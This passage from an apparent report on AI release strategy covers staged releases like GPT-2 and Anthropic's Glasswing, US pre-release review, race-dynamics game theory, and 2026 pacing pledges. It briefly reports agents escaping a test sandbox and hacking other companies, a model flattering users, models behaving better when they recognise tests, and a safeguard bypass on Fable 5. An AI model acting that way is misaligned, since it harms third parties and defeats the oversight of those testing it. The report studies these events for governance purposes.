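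Some of OpenAI's commitments have since lapsed. In 2023 it capped its investors' returns, partly to avoid being tempted to deploy something catastrophic for profit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. In a statement that year, it still defended gradual release and attributed its early caution over the language model GPT-2 to an older view that AGI would arrive in one jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on GPT-2's release, objected that OpenAI had released that model in stages and shared lessons at each one, exactly as it now recommended. By the summer of 2026 Altman was also worried about how fast companies build models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, he said that developers may have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities.

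### From GPT-2 to vetted users

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth the size of the largest. It published the next two in May and August, and the largest in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers tested whether readers believed the model's text and whether extremists could adapt it. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's output, and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

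That was weak evidence about later models, because GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be much use to a propagandist. The restriction also failed before OpenAI lifted it, because in August two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Neither the students nor OpenAI could take back a model they had published, because anyone who had downloaded its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) could keep them.

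With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights private and let people use the model through its servers, at first from a waiting list. Each public model then served as a trial for the next, and OpenAI could still change or withdraw it. In April 2025, for example, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users excessively. Small trials before the launch had gone well, since people tend to like flattery. OpenAI then began testing for flattery before launches, but only after it had released the update to hundreds of millions of people at once.

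A developer can avoid that by choosing its first users. In June 2026, under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 first to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term default. *Defenders-first* access has the narrower purpose of giving a model to people who protect software before people who might attack it, so that the defenders can fix the weaknesses the model could exploit.

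### Nine weeks for the defenders

Anthropic tried a staged release with Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers did not know about, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 7 April 2026 the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days.

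| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more, in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care |
| 9 June | The public gets Claude Fable 5; Glasswing partners get Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both new models after a US government order |
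| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |
| 6 October | Anthropic starts moving Glasswing members into a wider programme for security professionals, with three levels of access |

The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still stated that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. The decision may have been sound, because Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before, and testers inside and outside the company had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours. But nobody outside the company could have predicted the release date from what Anthropic had published.

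The first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical. Organisations that could repair their own code moved quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers and were much slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to them, of which they had patched 75, and some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly.

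More time did not clear the backlog. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities, found by several Claude models, to 680 open-source projects. It knew of 629 patches, or about 12%. Outside security firms had confirmed roughly 4,000 further flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported, though some were duplicates or not worth fixing. Anthropic had known of 421 patches around the start of September, so maintainers were completing a little over 20 a week. At that rate, patching the remaining reported flaws would take more than three years.

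Outsiders have questioned the numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's list of individual flaws when its dashboard showed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Some of that secrecy is necessary, because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That reason does not cover the promised 90-day report, which had missed a second deadline by the end of the summer, according to the security company Brinqa.

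The head start still did some good. Everyone who uses Firefox benefits from its 271 repairs. Maintainers also fixed a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Brinqa found that attacks using previously unknown flaws had not risen along with the number of flaws discovered. That is encouraging, but it may only mean that attackers did not have comparable models yet.

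### Government review before release

Mythos Preview also led the American government to get involved in decisions about release. In May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before launch (AI Law Wiki, 2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a broader system, giving the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). The agencies would also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to plan for up to 30 days of government access before release. Taking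 part is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) stresses that the order disclaims any power to require a licence.

Ten days later the government used export controls to force Fable 5, a public model, off the market. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards that made it identify software flaws, and the government responded by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company added a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests.

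Testing before launch had not settled how serious a bypass must be before someone withdraws a model. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that they follow a transparent process set out in law.

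After the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, critics with very different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system de facto preapproval, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called it voluntary in name only.

The agencies finished their framework in August, but the White House decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers largely missed this preview. Critics feared that the government was quietly deciding who got a head start, Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The framework was still unpublished on 13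 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-signers, 2026), they warned that secrecy could entrench the largest companies and leave Congress to write laws without seeing the rules already in use. They accepted that national security might justify withholding parts of the framework. This seems right, since developers who knew the exact test questions could train a model to look harmless on them. But that risk does not justify hiding which models the agencies review, how long they take or who makes the decision.

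The public is also learning less from the reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the order took effect. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

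### Rivals, hidden models and open weights

Every release shows competitors what is possible and attracts investment. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's managers declared a "code red", and in January 2023 Microsoft announced an investment in OpenAI reportedly worth $10 billion. If a release brings the next generation of models forward by a year, society loses some of the time that gradual release was supposed to provide. Restricting access only partly avoids this problem. The announcement of Mythos Preview showed competitors that such a model was possible, even though most could not use it. Withholding the announcement would have delayed that discovery, but everyone with software to protect would also have missed the warning.

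Another weakness of gradual release is that people can adjust only to models they know about. The model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result was stronger than anything it sold, and Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it. The faster AI improves, the more such a delay matters. Suppose public models are six months behind internal ones. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every year, internal models can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as public models can. If it doubles every three months, they can handle tasks four times as long, and a ministry that plans around the public models would be preparing for much weaker AI than already exists.

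Models can also do harm before release, which a schedule for public access does not prevent. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Nolan reports that Meta soon became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing.

As soon as developers start using a model internally, they can at least tell the public what it can do. Anthropic partly did this with Mythos Preview. This kind of disclosure would let legislators plan for current capabilities, though the public would still lack the everyday experience that OpenAI's 2023 argument relied on.

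Restricted access also favours those who get it. Many of Glasswing's launch partners were already among the world's largest technology companies. One partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, an advantage its competitors did not have. A repair to shared software such as Linux also protects small companies outside Glasswing, but a private benefit such as catching fraud does not. How much restricted access favours partners therefore depends largely on what they do with it. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but in June it had admitted about 200 organisations.

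Any restriction stops working when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. GPT-2's head start lasted only six months. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, and the AI Futures Project put China's best models about seven months behind. By early November, seven months after the April announcement, open-source maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws reported to them. A short restriction can still be worthwhile, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model an attacker uses later. But defenders have limited time, and on these figures a few dozen more people writing patches would help them more than finding another thousand flaws.

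### When a stage has taught something

A pause between stages is useful only if the developer might learn something that changes its next step. A condition set in advance is one sign that it might. In April, for example, Anthropic could have promised to hold back a public model until maintainers had patched half of the serious flaws it reported. They had patched 14% by late May, so the model would still have been held back. Anthropic instead tied the release to its own safeguards, which is a defensible choice. But its main discovery, that AI found flaws much faster than people could repair them, had no visible effect on the release date.

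The discovery affected how Anthropic spent its money, and the company began shifting its help from finding flaws to fixing them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Anthropic learned from the release how quickly volunteers would get through thousands of bug reports, which no laboratory test could have shown. OpenAI's new check for flattery is another example of learning from a release. The case for GPT-2 is weaker, because finding no misuse would have justified the next step whether the model was safe or just not very useful to criminals.

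Outsiders also need to be able to check what a developer says it learned. Garrity could spot the mismatch in Anthropic's figures because the company had published a list of individual flaws. Outsiders can't check the American reviews this way while the reports stay private.

It is harder to find out whether early access prevents attacks. Anthropic missed a chance to learn more when it added 150 organisations in June. They could not all start on the same day, because each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. If Anthropic had chosen the order at random among those that were ready, it could have compared the early starters with the late ones. Serious attacks are probably too rare for a comparison of that size to show a difference, but Anthropic could easily have measured the number of weeks between finding a flaw and installing the repair. A random order need not have increased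 the average wait.

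## Why competing developers need to coordinate

A developer that holds a model back while defenders repair their software can't make its competitors wait too. If five developers have comparable models and each independently has an 80% chance of waiting three months, the chance that all five wait is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A company that waits alone may also lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, which gives it a reason to wait less next time. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition about this problem. According to Axios, they wrote that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single company from slowing down alone.

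In a *race dynamic*, each competing developer gives up caution for fear that a rival will build AGI first. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had built a simple mathematical model of this 13 years earlier.

### Why the leader cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

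Every team values building a working AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a working AI, the other teams value that at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*, or how much worse a team considers a rival's success than its own. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the result depends on what the trailing team gains by overtaking. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can finish first by choosing a level just below s minus the lead. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − lead, so that is what overtaking is worth. If it yields, the leader's AI works with probability s and is worth 1 − e to the trailing team. Overtaking therefore pays when

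s − lead > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead ÷ e.

To stay in front, the leading team has to keep its level of precaution, s, at or below its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, s can be at most 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can raise s to 0.8, which lowers the chance of disaster to 20%. The leader can take every precaution if its lead is at least as large as e, while two teams that are exactly level take none.

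This can happen even if neither team is reckless. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that each team might repeatedly reduce its safety slightly in response to the other, until neither gains by going further. The same figures, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, show the value of an agreement.

| What the teams do | Chance of disaster | Value to the leader | Value to the trailing team |
|---|---|---|---|
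| Both take full precautions | 0% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Only the leader takes full precautions | 20% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Both race | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A leader that refuses to race makes the world safer here, but it hands the technology to a less careful rival. The leader can't eliminate the danger without the rival's help. Both teams prefer full precautions to a race, but the trailing team could raise its value from 0.5 to 0.8 by breaking an agreement, so the leader would want a way to check that the trailing team is complying. Lower enmity makes cheating less tempting. At e = 0.25, the trailing team would gain only 0.05 from it.

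### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider what happens when there are more teams and when teams know less about one another. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.5, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
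| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. A team with many competitors is unlikely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

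In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, not even their own, because they can't discover that the race is close. This would count against having developers monitor one another. But the model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so that a team ahead by 0.2 might have a 55% or a 98% chance of winning, depending on how much small leads matter. They find that it is safer for every team to know everyone's capability than for each to know only its own, unless small leads nearly always decide the race. Rivals who learn that they are far apart can be more cautious. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would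 fail to build one.

If the leading American AI companies disclosed their capabilities to each other, they would learn that they are nearly level, and rivals who learn this have the strongest reason to cut corners. The AI Futures Project put the gap between them at two months or less in late 2025. But these companies already follow each other's releases closely, so keeping capabilities secret would probably do little to ease that pressure, and it would make an agreement harder to check.

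### What the race model omits

The race in the earlier example happens only once, whereas AI companies compete with each new model. If the trailing team breaks an agreement, it gains 0.3. If both teams then race in every later contest, it gets 0.2 instead of 0.5 each time, a loss of 0.3. It therefore does better to keep the agreement if it expects more than one later contest. The prospect of these losses won't deter it if the next system is so powerful that there will be no later contest.

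*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised their own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

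The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and they also tended to choose it more when they were falling behind. If AI executives respond in the same way, seeing one company cut corners on safety could influence the others more than further warnings about the dangers. This is very uncertain, because the participants weren't running companies, and in the game only the player who took the risks could suffer the setback.

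The race model includes harm that the teams share, because a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. It leaves out harm to everyone else, and it treats no disaster as worse than losing to the most hated rival. If the teams valued a disaster at −1, the leader in the earlier example could raise its safety to 0.8, rather than 0.4, before a rival would gain by overtaking it. Teams that fear a disaster more are safer, even if they dislike each other just as much.

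*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) applies this idea to governments, which the original model also omits. In its model, two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. If both consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest, whatever the other does. If they fear it less, each may want to pause only if the other does too, and diplomacy can determine whether they pause. If they fear it even less and are nearly level, they will race. The paper cites opinion polls and expert statements as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. The model shows that a pause can be rational, but the polls don't show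 how the leaders of the United States and China weigh the danger.

None of these models includes society's readiness. A safe win counts as 1 even if millions of people lose their jobs the following year and no government has a way to pay them.

### When it pays to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would make companies willing to be careful together. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They treat the choice as a game between two companies that can each cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates. Cooperating is rational when

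p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where a is the value of cooperating together, b of cooperating alone, c of defecting against a company that cooperates, and d of both defecting.

Suppose two companies each gain 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, but if only one defects, it gains 12 and the other gains 0. Each company then does better by defecting, whatever the other does. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and in a single round, trusting the other company to cooperate doesn't change the better choice. But if fines or lost customers reduce a defector's gain by 3, defecting yields 9 if the other company cooperates and 1 if it defects. Cooperating is then the better choice for a company that is more than 50% confident the other will cooperate. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each helps in this example.

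| Condition | How it might come about | Change in the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Companies let outsiders inspect their work | p rises | 50% |
| Shared gains | Customers pay more when the whole industry is safer | a rises from 10 to 12 | 25% |
| Limited exposure | Careful companies get early access to new chips | b rises from 0 to 0.5 | 33% |
| Limited advantage | Competitors shut cheats out of joint safety research | c falls from 9 to 7 | 25% |
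| Shared loss | An accident anywhere would bring harsh rules for everyone | d falls from 1 to 0.5 | 33% |

The conditions also affect each other. A company that sees its competitor's incentives improve has more reason to trust it, and if the company shows that trust, the competitor tends to return it. Distrust spreads the same way.

Askell and colleagues also consider why drug companies don't cut back on safety to beat each other to market, although they too profit from being first. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make failures expensive for the company that causes them. These pressures are weaker for AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. The comparison suggests that coordination doesn't have to rest on goodwill, but also that developers can't achieve it entirely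 by themselves, since some of the pressures, such as fines, have to come from a government.

Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete to build the most useful model at the lowest price. But competition law exists partly to stop rivals from making agreements that harm customers, and in 2026 companies and officials disagreed about which AI agreements it allows.

### What developers would have to coordinate

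An orderly introduction of AGI would require developers to coordinate on at least release timing, incident reports, safety standards, warnings to governments and the sharing of benefits.

Developers could coordinate by agreeing on a release condition rather than a shared release date. For example, before releasing any model that can find serious software flaws on its own, they could give defenders a fixed number of weeks with it. The condition should cover internal use as well, since a model can escape from a test before its release.

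When that happened to OpenAI in July 2026, other developers had an interest in learning how. A shared system for incident reports would let each company check its own tests for the same weakness. American nuclear operators have something similar in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. It has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties. If they are right, AI companies that write a common safety standard should also want someone outside the industry to enforce it.

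Warnings are harder to coordinate, because a company that reveals a danger may also reveal how far ahead it is. Rivals can react quickly to such signals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In Ding's model, a laboratory with proof of a danger can either publish it so that defenders can act, or stay silent. If it publishes, a competitor may speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories lose most from this, so in the model they stay silent more often.

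Paying laboratories to issue warnings doesn't necessarily stop competitors from speeding up in response. In one example, using invented figures that fit Ding's equations, the competitor speeds up after 50% of warnings. Raising the reward by 50% produces 50% more warnings, but the competitor then speeds up after 75% of them. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can make competitors much less likely to speed up after each public warning. A government office could provide one, though the public would then have to trust it to act on what it hears. Even without such a channel, the warnings a laboratory chooses to give reduce the overall danger in Ding's model if its only reward for giving them is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too.

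The race model shows why a leader might share the benefits out of self-interest. In the earlier example, suppose the winner must give the loser a sixth of the prize. A safe win is then worth 0.83, and losing to a safe winner is worth 0.67. The trailing team could still overtake a fully careful leader by accepting a 20% chance of disaster, but that gamble is also worth 0.67 (0.8 × 0.83), so it has nothing to gain. The leader can therefore take full precautions and get 0.83, instead of the 0.4 it would get from racing. For this to work, both teams have to believe that the winner will share the prize. MacAskill and Moorhouse saw the same difficulty in promises between countries.

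### Early attempts to avoid a race

GoodAI, the Czech company behind the 2018 roadmap of AGI decisions, tried to get developers and researchers talking about these problems while AGI still seemed distant. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl et al., 2017) reports on a small workshop at GoodAI's Prague office in May 2017. It recommends that companies first cooperate where little is at stake commercially, such as in training researchers, and build trust from there. It also proposes an "AI safety helpline" that would let any developer get advice without revealing its identity or project. A helpline could reach companies that would never join an alliance, though an adviser who doesn't know what a caller is building can give only general help.

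A second workshop followed in Tokyo that October, and in January 2018 GoodAI opened the question to the public with a prize competition. Rosa (2018) reports in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that 194 people from 41 countries registered and that the competition received 59 entries. The judges scored them on impact, feasibility, ethics, novelty and how likely the companies and governments involved were to accept them. Six entries shared $15,000, but the judges concluded that none offered a complete and robust solution. The competition attracted a wide range of ideas for little money, but it couldn't change the incentives of the companies in the race.

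In 2018 the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit concerned with emerging technologies, held a meeting on AGI and the great powers. About 50 people attended, including employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. The resulting white paper, *Artificial General Intelligence* by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, also recommends starting with low-stakes cooperation. It calls for shared benchmarks and a community of experts and decision-makers who trust one another enough to act quickly in a crisis. Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written the race model, also co-wrote the white paper, which qualifies his earlier result about information. It suggests that in practice, the main effect of sharing more information is probably to increase trust between teams.

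The white paper compares AGI with nuclear weapons and the space race. Satellites can spot a uranium plant or a launch site, but Duettmann and colleagues doubted that anyone could reliably monitor all AGI developers, partly because nobody knew how much hardware AGI would need. Their doubt now looks too pessimistic, at least while the most capable systems need the large data centres that inspectors would monitor under *Plan A*. The meeting's list of participants includes nobody from a Chinese AI company, which was an important gap given the meeting's subject.

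Duettmann and colleagues praised OpenAI's new charter as a public signal of cooperation. In it, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it instead. But a competitor can't rely on this promise while developers still disagree about what AGI is.

### Can competition protect people better?

Some people think that competition is a better safeguard than coordination because it stops any one developer from gaining too much power. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership report that participants in the Tokyo workshop questioned whether a race was bad at all. They thought competition could encourage focus and bring out the best solutions, while too much compromise might produce something that nobody wanted. They also thought that an AGI made of many specialised parts with different owners could mean a better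 balance of power. GoodAI moved from talking about avoiding the race to talking about managing it, with the aim of making it "okay to come second".

The race model gives this view some support, because the safest leader in the model is one that nobody can catch. Such a company would have no competitive reason to cut corners, but it would also be the hardest to restrain if it misused its power. The model leaves out that danger because it counts every safe win as a success. Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion that teams merge has the same drawback.

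Competing developers limit one another's power best when their capabilities are nearly equal, but that is also when they have the strongest reason to neglect safety. Competition therefore can't replace a common minimum safety standard. A standard can still shield the companies that write it from competition, for example if only a large firm can afford the required tests. Developers could reduce that risk by publishing the rules, letting any company join, and leaving prices and products out of the agreement. Customers would still have several suppliers, and no single company would control the technology.

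## What developers have agreed and done about pace

Frontier developers promised to cooperate on safety years before any of them talked about slowing down together. In 2026 the heads of several companies endorsed pacing, and one company delayed a training run. But the developers' joint pledges do not limit how fast they can develop AI.

### Pledges made before 2026

The clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter about helping a safety-conscious rival would typically apply when the rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI would judge the odds and the rival's character, and it has never publicly invoked the clause. When its president said in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun, several American rivals were level with OpenAI or close behind, and it kept competing with all of them. OpenAI could say that none of them met the clause's conditions, and no outsider could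 prove otherwise.

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Amazon and Meta later joined. It supports safety research, publishes good practice and helps members share information about threats. This work is a useful start on the incident reporting developers need from each other, but membership doesn't commit a company to any particular pace.

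The pledge that came closest to pacing was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to decide what level of risk was intolerable and to publish its rules before the next summit, in February 2025. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Taken literally, this is a promise to stop, but each company would judge for itself whether it had crossed its own threshold. Most of the leading American developers published their rules. Some other signatories missed the deadline, and nobody could penalise them. In 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish such rules.

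### From an option to slow down to a plan

In June 2026 Anthropic called for developers to have the option to slow down and a way to verify that others had done the same. OpenAI replied that governments must decide. Both were partly right, because only a government can bind a developer that refuses to join, but it can't enforce a limit that nobody knows how to check.

The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July. It committed no company to anything, because the people who signed it don't set training schedules. Still, their employers compete hard to recruit and keep them, and within seven weeks the head of Anthropic had adopted their phrase.

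| Date in 2026 | Instrument | What it asks for | Whom it binds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's call | A way to slow down that others can verify | Nobody | Nobody yet |
| 28 July | Employees' statement | Joint action, because no company can easily slow down alone | Nobody | Nobody |
| 12 September | Amodei's three steps | Evaluators inside companies, then limits agreed among democracies, then talks with authoritarian states | Anthropic, on the first step only | The evaluators |
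| 29 September | White House Accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Six companies, "morally" | Auditors and company boards |
| 30 November | Amodei's five principles | A federal law on testing and pace | Nobody unless Congress acts | Government agencies, licensed testers and evaluators |
| 30 November | Anthropic's own delays | Six weeks before a training run, 14 days before research use | Anthropic, by its own choice | Evaluators, if Anthropic gives them the records |

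Earlier in the year, Dario Amodei had called even substantially slowing AI untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. By September he had changed his mind, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack alarmed him, and he thought every developer should act as if it had happened to them.

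He still thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. Studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them directly. He argues that if slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous, they could use that time to greatly reduce the risk.

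Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company admits *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists with roughly the same access as an employee. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, but the other two also depend on other developers and on governments.

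According to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman replied that OpenAI also needed to pace the frontier and would admit evaluators too. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours. Agreement came easily partly because the essay did not specify a pace, so a chief executive could endorse it without postponing any model.

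### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders cannot see whether a company is keeping a promise to hold a model back from its own researchers, so Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds broader safety reasons. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its public release, when the company may already have been using it for months. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. In addition, a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it would gain from the idea, but its reasons hold regardless of who does the work.

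Anthropic started giving outside evaluators access to its internal AI tools in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Among other conditions for independence, Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can make it remove sensitive information.

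On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on internal data and interviews with staff. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it. If that is right, an institution that thought it had four years to prepare may have two.

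Readers can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable in a study about acceleration. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence, which is better than redacting without telling readers. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. Legislators could then read the full version in private without giving it to a competitor.

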